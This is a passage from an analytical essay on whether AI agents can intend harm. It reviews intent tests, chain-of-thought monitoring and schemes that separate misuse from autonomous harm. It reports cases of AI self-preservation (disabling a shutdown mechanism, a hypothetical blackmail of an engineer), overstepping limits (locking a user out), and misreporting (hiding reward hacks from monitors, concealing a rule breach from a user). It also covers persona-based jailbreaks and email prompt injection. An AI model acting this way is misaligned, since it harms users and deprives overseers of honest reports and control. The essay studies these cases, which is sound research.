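The agent may still have obliquely intended the costs. If it foresaw that a break-in was practically certain to force the company into repairs, it is in the same position as the aircraft owner. If it thought repairs were merely possible and went ahead without justification, it was reckless. If it never considered them but should have, it was negligent. The action, the damage and the direct intentions are the same in all three cases, and only the agent's expectations differ.

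Suppose the agent instead blackmails an engineer, threatening to reveal her affair unless she sends it the marking scheme. She complies because she is afraid. If she already feared exposure unless she sent the scheme, perhaps because somebody else had threatened her, the agent would gain nothing by making its own threat. The agent therefore directly intends her fear, just as it intended access to the server. A break-in might frighten her just as badly, but in that case her fear wouldn't help the agent.

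The agent may not want to reveal the affair, since a threat works best if it never has to be carried out. Lawyers use the term "conditional intent" for a plan to do something only if a condition is met. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had not intended violence because he would have hurt the drivers only if they had refused to give up their keys. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence, though Ashton notes that other courts have reached the opposite conclusion.

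### Inferring intent from behaviour

The table requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs. Nobody knows these for a real system, but a tester can still give the agent the marking scheme and see whether it breaks in anyway. This is the behavioural version of the definition that Ward and colleagues propose: if an agent changes its behaviour when somebody guarantees an outcome, that is evidence that it intended that outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the original for an agent that always chooses the best available policy, however its circumstances change, and departs from a default only when it gains by doing so, though few real systems come close to meeting these conditions.

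They first applied it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one. Another agent, trained with the coin in varied places, did change course. Anyone who watched the two agents only on the original levels would think both were equally intent on getting the coin.

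Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended the user to get medical help. In another trial, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

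One result shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the refusal means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or the word "C-4" may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm and less on being helpful. Under either explanation, the sentence that guaranteed the outcome also affected GPT-4 in another way, which can happen whenever a tester guarantees an outcome by changing the text given to a language model.

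These demonstrations used only a handful of prompts. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, a user has a headache and the model can suggest a painkiller. The user then turns out to have taken one already, and the model is marked correct if it switches to another helpful answer. The largest models scored almost perfectly and the smallest did worst. The scores partly measure reading comprehension, since a model that misses that the user has already taken a painkiller fails whatever its intentions.

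Another set of questions tested whether models would recommend unethical means to a goal. In one, a user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to the user's boss. A model would show intent if it recommended spreading rumours about the boss only when the boss's job was the one at stake. None of the models did so consistently. Some Llama models often chose the unethical option whether or not the boss's job was at stake. That is still concerning, but it counts against intent in this sense because the rumours were not a response to the obstacle. GPT-4 wrote the questions and was also one of the models tested. A model that picks the ethical answer from a list might also act differently as an agent with tools.

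For the 2026 paper *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, human raters read records of harm by AI agents that control a computer and judged whether each agent had worked towards the harm deliberately or caused it by mistake. The raters' agreement across all the questions they answered was 0.453, where 1 would be perfect. They found it especially hard to agree on whether a behaviour was harmful and whether the instruction behind it was innocent.

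*Model Incrimination*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from the premise that confusion can produce the same behaviour as malice. It provides six test environments in which agents do something worrying, so that investigators can practise finding out why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one such investigation, in which models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. Investigators traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion.

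Anthropic has automated part of this work with a system called CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for edits to the prompt that change the model's behaviour. It needs many samples because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the edit made a difference. Anthropic also asked other models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Predictors with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript. Looking inside the machine has not yet helped much with this task, although Ashton counted it as a great advantage over judging people.

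### Does the test presuppose a mind?

The counterfactual definition explains intention in terms of preferences and beliefs, so anyone who doubts that a machine has them can reject conclusions about what the machine intends. Whether language models have them is a separate dispute, but the doubt arises even for simpler systems. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which a person who intends a result wants it, believes that the action might cause it, and acts because of that belief. Some game-playing programs learn which moves earn points without learning to predict what a move will do. Such a program might count as wanting points, because its training rewards them, but it is doubtful that it has any belief about how its move will earn them.

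The behavioural version avoids this problem but applies to too many systems. A thermostat turns the heating off when somebody lights a fire in the room. Its behaviour changes once warmth is guaranteed, so under a literal reading of the test, it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They answer that it is more appropriate to speak of intent the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, which makes intent a matter of degree.

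Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring a system's degree of intentionality directly, by scoring it from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time and coherence, and averaging the scores. They have not yet tried this on real systems. A high score would show that a system generally behaves like something with intentions, but not whether it intended a particular harm, which is what the investigator of a break-in needs to know.

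Even when a person's beliefs and preferences are known, whether they intend a harm can depend on how someone describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If it treats them as one event, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single event is the right description when the person diverting the trolley cannot imagine the man surviving.

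Hinton's warning raises the same difficulty. An AI that wants to avoid being switched off needs people out of the way, and their deaths might serve no other purpose for it. But if killing them is the only method it considers, it would be perverse to say that it intended only to get them out of the way and not to kill them.

The refinement about circumstances also has an odd consequence. In the worked example, suppose the agent breaks in, learns how the test is marked and fails anyway. Because the knowledge made no difference, the smallest set of circumstances that satisfies the condition seems to exclude that occasion, which would mean the agent did not intentionally acquire the knowledge. But a burglar who opens a safe and finds it empty still meant to open it. The simple version of Ward and colleagues' definition meets Ashton's requirement that intent should not depend on success, but the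 final version appears not to, although they believe they meet it.

### Harms that an agent foresees and does not want

A more serious objection for anyone worried about harm is that the definition leaves out foreseen side effects. Ward and colleagues meant it to cover only direct intent. But Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than on purpose, because they may pursue one result single-mindedly and lack the common sense to stop.

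Coding agents already cause damage that they don't directly intend. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", where an agent completes the innocent task it was given but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. The user sees that the task is done and may never look for the damage. An agent that deleted unrelated files would have done the same work if the files had not been there, so it did not directly intend to delete them.

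Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, confirmed that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same gap. Applied to the aircraft owner, it implies that he intends to collect the insurance but not to kill anyone. Ashton's remedy is to add a separate test for side effects. Choose a threshold *C*, close to 1. An agent that intends some result by doing *a* also obliquely intends a side effect *s* if, by its own estimate, either

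P(*s* | *a*) > *C*  or  P(*s* | *a* and the intended result) > *C*

The second condition covers the case of the unreliable bomb. Neither condition requires anyone to know what the agent values, which is useful because an AI system's predictions may be easier to check than its preferences. But somebody has to choose the threshold *C*, and the test counts trivial side effects as well as terrible ones. For example, by planting the bomb, the owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping. Foreseen harms also aren't always wrong. A surgeon is certain to wound the patient, but the reason for the operation justifies it, and a threshold can't capture that reason.

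Hinton's recent warning that an AI might see people as an obstacle describes direct intent. The AI would want people gone because their absence would help it reach its goal. But an AI could also cover the world's farmland with data centres, knowing that people would starve, without caring whether they did. Those deaths would be obliquely intended under Ashton's definition, but not intended under Ward and colleagues'. An account of whether machines could decide to harm people has to include that case.

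## Whether language models can have intentions

Both the legal grades of fault and the formula from Ward and colleagues refer to what an agent believes and wants. Suppose the cost-cutting agent writes in its chain of thought that the purchasing officer is in the way, and then locks her out of the accounts. That sentence could express a real aim, but it could also be what a ruthless manager in a novel would think, or just a likely string of words. Choosing between these readings requires a view about what it takes to have an aim, and philosophers disagree about that.

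Whether a language model has intentions is a separate question from whether it is conscious. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of several such states. A system could have both without feeling anything, and researchers' tests for intention in language models do not require consciousness.

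### Intentions as a way of predicting behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical makeup, as an engineer could predict when an alarm clock will ring from its springs and gears. The second is to assume that it works as designed, as most people do when they look at the clock's dial. This is quicker but fails if the clock malfunctions. The third, the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, an observer might predict that a chess program will not take a knight because it knows that it would lose a rook and does not want to. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs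 and desires in the fullest sense.

Dennett argues that beliefs and desires pick out real patterns. In one of his examples, a woman on the telephone learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. Dennett imagines Martians who make the same prediction by calculating the physics of everything involved. The eavesdropper's success would look like a miracle to them, because they would have missed the pattern that made it easy. Unlike the Martians, people who investigate AI agents can't calculate from billions of weights what an agent will do when its first password fails. But if they assume that it wants the officer locked out, they can predict that it will look for another password.

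Critics complain that this makes believers far too common, since Dennett applies the method to thermostats, clams and even lightning. He answers that some attributions don't help us predict anything. We can already predict that a lectern will stay where it is without saying that it "wants" to. His earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempts to predict it, which seems to make intention depend partly on the observer. By 1981 he insisted that belief is objective, because the observer cannot decide whether the predictions come true.

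The philosopher Ned Block raised the harder case of a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next one. Someone using the intentional stance would predict this machine's behaviour as well as a person's, yet the machine does no thinking. If Block is right, it matters how a system produces its behaviour, and researchers can examine that directly in language models.

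### Looking for beliefs and desires inside the network

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents a fact and plays the right part in producing behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. One of their main examples is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello.

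The model was trained only on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, with no rules and no board, and learned to continue them with legal moves. Li's team then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. Because the probe might have reconstructed the board from the moves by itself, the team also edited the model's internal activity to change a square. The model then changed its moves to suit the new board. The model did equally well in games with an opening move that the team had left out of its training.

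The model kept track of the board, apparently because that helped it predict the next move. But tracking the board is closer to having a belief than a desire, and the experiment gave no evidence that the model wanted to win.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have desires. They think the most serious obstacle is that a small change in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a lot, which is hard to reconcile with one steady aim. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another was writing the day before. Alternatively, a single aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the behaviour, and the model may say things it does not believe in order to serve that aim.

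A separate agent in each conversation is enough for Hinton's argument, since an agent needs to keep an aim only until its task ends. In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein had little evidence that models could keep an aim even that long. They cited chatbots in short bargaining games, where one chatbot made more generous offers after playing the recipient. Since then, the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem have kept to a single goal for 11 days.

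### A threat from a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, accept that chatbots behave as if they had aims but deny that the aims belong to the model. In their view, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user in early 2023 that it would probably put its own survival before the user's if it had to choose, the model was continuing a dialogue as a certain kind of character would. Models learn from internet text, which includes many people expressing a wish to live and many stories about computers that turn on their makers, so they can play either part. The researchers see no hidden actor with its own plans behind these characters, and describe the behavior as "role-play all the way down".

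"Role play with large language models" gives the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not picked one, and only keeps its answers consistent with one another. If the human gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the chatbot's reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. The motives of a character the chatbot plays could be equally unsettled.

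The argument applies less well to current agents. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit itself by writing the object down in a monologue that the user does not see, and a model can do this in a chain of thought. They were also writing about models that had been through only the first stage of training. They called the effect of later reinforcement learning "unclear" and said it might start to break down the distinction between the model and its characters.

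Even if a model is only playing a role, it can cause harm. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage in character, and that its victims would find little comfort in knowing it was role-playing. An agent playing a ruthless manager can still lock out the purchasing officer. The role-play view is more useful for preventing harm, because changing the role a model plays may change what it does.

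### The case that text predictors want nothing

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from text cannot connect its words to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein recount their thought experiment, in which a hyper-intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people chatting over it. The octopus handles small talk well, but when one islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, the octopus cannot respond sensibly because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string likely words together without meaning anything by them. If so, the agent's sentence about the purchasing officer is not evidence that it had an aim.

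*AI and World Models* (2026) likewise denies that a language model contains any beliefs. It explains that people think otherwise because they instinctively attribute a mind to anything that talks, a tendency that may have evolved along with language. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot has beliefs, but it doesn't show that the impression is false, since people just as automatically attribute minds to other people, who do have them.

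Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produced the text, as scientists do about particles they cannot see. A model trained only to predict words may come to represent the world because that improves its predictions, as the Othello model came to represent the board. Many models now also learn from images.

"Text predictor" describes only the first stage of training. Later stages reward results, and an agent gets feedback from the computer it is working on. When it deletes a file and then reads an error message because the file no longer exists, its words are connected to the file in a way that the octopus's words never were to the catapult. This weakens the argument that the agent could not want anything, but it doesn't prove that it does.

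### Evidence about a particular case

An investigator who wants to know whether the agent meant to lock the officer out can start by running the same situation many times. Shanahan and colleagues suggest this as a way to tell why a chatbot says something false. A chatbot that is making something up will give widely varying answers, while one that has absorbed a wrong fact will repeat it. One that plays a deceiver may also be consistent, but its story should change with its audience. They imagine a chatbot selling a car to two buyers, one who knows the mileage but not the age and another who knows the age but not the mileage. A dishonest seller would lie to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know, so a tester can expose it by playing both buyers.

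Researchers can apply the counterfactual test in practice by changing the agent's incentives. If the agent has already met its savings target and still locks the officer out, meeting the target was not its reason, or not its only one.

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly models pursue goals in general. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it is given. Poor results alone could mean that the model lacks the ability, so the researchers test the component skills separately and estimate how well the model would do if it used them fully. For example, if they estimate that a model could complete 80 per cent of the tasks but it completes only 60 per cent, the gap suggests that it is not fully using its abilities. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short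 in this way.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones can also fail to stick to a goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on computing tasks fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent when Google DeepMind researchers gave it plausible but wrong advice, according to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026). The model may have given more weight to following the user's suggestion than to finishing the task, or it may have believed the advice.

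A low score for goal-directedness isn't always a fault, since a model that refuses to cheat also leaves some of its abilities unused. The tester chooses which goal to score the model against, and a model that does badly on that goal may be doing well on another. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, offers evidence that does not depend on the model's own statements. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model activated a representation of "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in a different rhyme. This is planning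 in a fairly literal sense, because the model represented a word in advance and shaped the sentence to reach it. Finding a plan to harm somebody that is spread over hundreds of an agent's steps is much harder, and CHIVE's results suggest that interpretability tools do not yet add much to reading the transcript.

### How far to trust written reasoning

The chain of thought is the easiest evidence to get, and it can be very informative. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a second model could catch reward hacking by o3-mini, one of the company's 2025 models, far more effectively when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. This worked even when the second model was GPT-4o, which is weaker than o3-mini.

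OpenAI tried penalising models whenever their reasoning mentioned a hack, and found that under enough pressure they learn to hide their intent rather than stop hacking. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, is named after the mistake of training against evidence of misbehaviour, which teaches a model to evade detection.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gave figures on what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run that contributed to no production model. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related terms became 61 per cent rarer. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2 per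 cent to about 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so training on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

Anyone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving while it was getting worse. However, it still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning was less reliable but not useless.

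Anthropic has accidentally trained on the chain of thought at least twice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the chain of thought to its training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

A model's reasoning can also become misleading when training doesn't penalise talk of hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks they could hack, with a common penalty for drifting far from how the models originally wrote. The models learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly, perhaps because honest-sounding text stayed closer to their original writing. OpenAI has found that its models reason more about feedback and oversight as training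 goes on. It warns that such reasoning may not stay visible, and that it can be hard to tell whether a model seeks a high score for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task. METR (2025) discusses a Google DeepMind experiment in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro had to solve a hard question in one science while making their reasoning appear to be about another. Neither model could fool a monitor without help. But breaking a simple rule takes much less thought, so a model could more easily keep that thought out of its written reasoning. Newer models may also be better at disguising their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for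 this ability did not exist yet.

An admission of intent in the chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an incident in which a tool returned something unexpected to an agent built from an official tutorial. Gemini 3 wrote that a rule forbade what it was about to do and that it could refuse instead. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user, and reasoned about what an evaluator would be able to see. Shanahan could still call this a character's reasoning. But the concealment matched the written plan, and a jury would infer intent from such a match if a person had done the same.

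### If there is no intention inside

If Bender is right that no language model has ever wanted anything, then the agent did not lock the purchasing officer out on purpose, and any blame would lie with people rather than the agent. An investigator could still predict that similar agents with the same target and access will lock people out, and will try another route if the first one fails. Hinton's warning depends only on that prediction, because his "want" can be shorthand for a tendency to choose whatever actions lead to a certain outcome, and to find others if someone blocks those.

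However, one reason for denying that models have intentions would also weaken the warning. If a model has no aims because its behaviour changes with every rewording of the prompt, it is unlikely to keep up a long effort against people who are trying to stop it. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how steadily agents pursue a goal, but not on whether they understand what words refer to, which is the question the octopus example raises.

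## Telling misuse from autonomous harm

The purchasing officer cannot log in. Her manager may have told the agent to lock her out because he dislikes her. A supplier whose contract she had questioned may have hidden the same instruction in an email the agent read. Or the agent may have locked her out on its own initiative because she kept reversing its cancellations. The access log could look the same in all three cases, but only the third is the danger Hinton has in mind.

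Researchers have sorted AI harms by cause for years, so their categories are a natural starting point for telling misuse from autonomous harm. But they often classify the same event differently, even though their categories have similar names.

### How four classifications divide the harms

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the already common division between misuse and accident risks. Misuse risks are "the possibility that people use AI in an unethical manner", most clearly when they act out of malice. Accident risks are "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways", such as a crash after a self-driving car misreads the road. The paper adds a structural perspective, which covers how technology "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". Its example is the European railway system before the First World War,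 whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to bring on the war, although nobody misused the trains and they worked as designed.

This scheme has no category for a system that deliberately does harm. An agent that locks out the officer to meet its savings target has behaved in an unintended way, so it falls into the same category as the car that misread the road.

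*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, separates deliberate harm by an AI system, which it calls misalignment, from misuse, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user goes against the developer's intent and "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm". In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". A mistake is "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" when the system did not know they would. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks are "harms arising from multi-agent dynamics", in which several people, organisations or AI systems interact and correcting any one of them would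 not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for different remedies. A developer can counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous abilities and watching for suspicious users. It can counter misalignment by supervising training better and treating the model as an untrusted insider. The two aims can conflict, because an agent that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to do serious harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle.

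Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" much more broadly than the Model Penal Code, which requires the person to be aware that the result is practically certain. They count a system as knowing about a harm if it acts "for intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse", meaning reasons present in the system or its training that it could in principle predict. The system need not be able to put the reason into words. By this definition, a lending model that marks down applicants from minority groups is misaligned, but an assistant that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has only made a mistake.

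The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, divides AI risks into three categories. Misuse is "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm", malfunctions are "where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways", and systemic risks "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy". The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside problems such as invented legal citations. The term covers only scenarios in which people could regain control at extreme cost or not at all. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule but is back under control an hour later is therefore a reliability problem rather than a case of loss of control.

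Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and coded them by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether the cause was "a decision or action made by humans" or one made by an AI system. A risk is intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Timing is whether the risk occurs before deployment or "after the AI model has been trained and deployed". Each feature also has an "other" category for unclear or mixed cases.

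| Feature | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13% |

Coding entity and intent separately allows an AI system to be the intentional cause of a harm, so the agent that locks out the officer can now be classified separately from the confused car. However, an "expected outcome" counts as intended, and this includes side effects that the system foresees but does not want. The aircraft owner with the bomb therefore intends his passengers' deaths under this definition, though not under Ward and colleagues' formula. Slattery and colleagues also concede that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, so assigning each risk to one or the other is a simplification.

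The percentages describe which risks the frameworks discuss, not how often harm happens. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview* applies the same coding to reported incidents in the public AI Incident Database. About half of the incidents were intentional. Malicious actors account for the largest group, and the vast majority of those cases are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. People therefore appear to have caused most of the deliberate harm recorded so far. However, the reports are voluntary, and a scam with a victim is easier to notice than an AI agent that quietly broke a rule.

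A language model classifies the incidents because there are too many reports for people to read. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents and then settled their differences. On entity, intent and timing, all eight language models tested agreed with the experts' final answers more often than the experts had originally agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the models, but the experts' initial disagreement suggests that written reports often leave doubt about what caused a harm and whether it was intended.

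### One event under four headings

Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself because its training rewarded it for agreeing with people. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, this is an accident. Shah and colleagues count it as misalignment, which for them includes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They cite an experiment in which a model's opinion of an argument matched the user's stated view 80 per cent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses chatbots that encourage dangerous acts in its section on malicious use, but notes that such effects can be unintended. Slattery and colleagues would probably classify the AI system as the cause and the harm as unintentional, and their separate list of harms puts such advice or encouragement under "toxic content".

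The schemes also disagree about malicious developers. If a company builds a model to spy on its customers, an investigator can blame the company under three of the schemes. But Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so harm that the developer intended is neither. Their definitions suit a developer planning its own safeguards, but an outside investigator can't assume that the developer is innocent.

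Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the same about its categories. Such categories are adequate for a survey of risks, but someone investigating a particular event needs more definite questions.

### Three questions to ask about a harm

The definitions of misuse depend on whether a person was trying to do harm, and Shah and colleagues add whether anyone gave the instruction and what the system knew. Applied to a single event, these become three questions:

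1. Did a human aim at this harm?
2. Did a human instruct this action, or foreseeably invite it?
3. Did the system recognise that its principals would object?

To aim at a harm is to intend it directly, as an end or as a means. If a human aimed at the harm and got the system to bring it about, the case is misuse. If no human aimed at the harm and none instructed or invited the action, the harm was autonomous. The system then either overrode its principals' wishes or blundered, depending on what it recognised. If nobody aimed at the harm but somebody invited it, that person was reckless or negligent, and the case is neither misuse nor autonomous harm.

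A human foreseeably invites an action if a reasonable person in the same position would have expected something like it. "Cancel whatever we don't need" invites a few wrong cancellations, but not the theft of an administrator's password. What counts as foreseeable changes with what people know. A company could once have said truthfully that nobody expected an office agent to steal passwords. After several well-publicised thefts, a company that gives the same agent the same instruction and access is partly inviting another theft, so more of the fault lies with the humans even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

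"Recognise" is narrower here than Shah and colleagues' "know", because it requires the agent to represent, when it acts, that a principal would object. Evidence of this might come from the agent's written reasoning, or from how it behaves when a tester changes the situation. For example, if it hides an action from the manager but stops hiding it once he has given permission, it was probably keeping track of his objection. When principals disagree, whether the agent recognised an objection has to be assessed separately for each of them.

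The agent that locks the officer out on its own initiative is a simpler case than the ones that follow, because no person intended the lockout, asked for it or had reason to expect it. If the agent also concealed the lockout, it acted knowingly as well as autonomously.

| Case | Did a human aim at this harm? | Did a human instruct or invite the action? | Did the system recognise that its principals would object? | Result |
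|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity | Yes, if its user was serious | Yes | Its user would not have; unclear for its developer | Misuse if serious, reckless if not |
| A state-backed group has an AI system carry out most of its hacking | Yes | Yes | Apparently not, because the hackers deceived it | Misuse |
| An outsider hides instructions in a web page or email | Yes, the outsider | Yes, the outsider | Usually not | Misuse |
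| Someone secretly trains a model to serve one party | Yes, whoever trained it | Yes, through training | Probably, if it hides its loyalty | Misuse, though it looks autonomous |
| A company gives an agent a vague goal and leaves it alone | No | Depends on what was foreseeable | Often unknown | Undecided |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Nobody except perhaps the person harmed | Not instructed, possibly invited | Often unknown | Undecided |
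| One agent instructs another to do harm | No | No | The first agent may, even if the second does not | Autonomous if one agent chose the harm, otherwise undecided |

### Cases with a human aim

In April 2023, an anonymous user created ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's models into agents. The user gave it five goals, the first of which was to destroy humanity, and let it act without asking permission for each step. ChaosGPT searched the web for destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested. It then posted about the bomb on Twitter but did little beyond that.

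ChaosGPT chose its own subgoals, as Hinton's argument requires, but the user supplied the murderous goal. The episode is therefore evidence that an agent may pursue such a goal when given one, but not that it would form one by itself. The user may well have been joking. If so, no human intended harm, and the stunt would have been reckless only if ChaosGPT had been competent enough to cause it.

In November 2025, Anthropic made a hacking campaign public in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques, records that the operators split the attacks into separate tasks and used invented personas to get past Claude's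 safeguards. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, on the false premise that it was doing defensive security testing.

Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but this was still misuse because people chose the targets and wanted their secrets. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets still decides to attack. The fix depends on what Claude recognised. A model that fell for a cover story needs to get better at spotting cover stories. If Claude had seen through the story and carried on, the attack would still have been misuse, but Anthropic would also have had a model that was willing to help with an attack.

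Suppose Claude had also broken into a company that nobody had selected. The extra break-in would be misuse if the harm is described broadly as espionage, which the hackers intended. But no human intended a break-in at that particular company, so under a narrower description it would be autonomous harm. The narrower description is better for an investigator, who can trace the attacks on the chosen companies to the hackers' instructions but can't explain Claude's choice of another company that way. A single operation can therefore contain both misuse and autonomous harm.

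In a prompt injection attack, an outsider uses someone else's AI agent to do harm. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the person it works for. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

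The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses prompt injection mainly among malfunctions, and such attacks don't quite fit Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, because the attacker is not the user. If we instead ask whether any human intended the harm, prompt injection counts as misuse, because the attacker intended it, even though everyone the agent acts for is innocent. But agents can also pick up instructions that nobody planted. If an agent reads a sarcastic forum post advising people to fix their computers by deleting everything, and follows the advice, there is no attacker and the agent has made a mistake.

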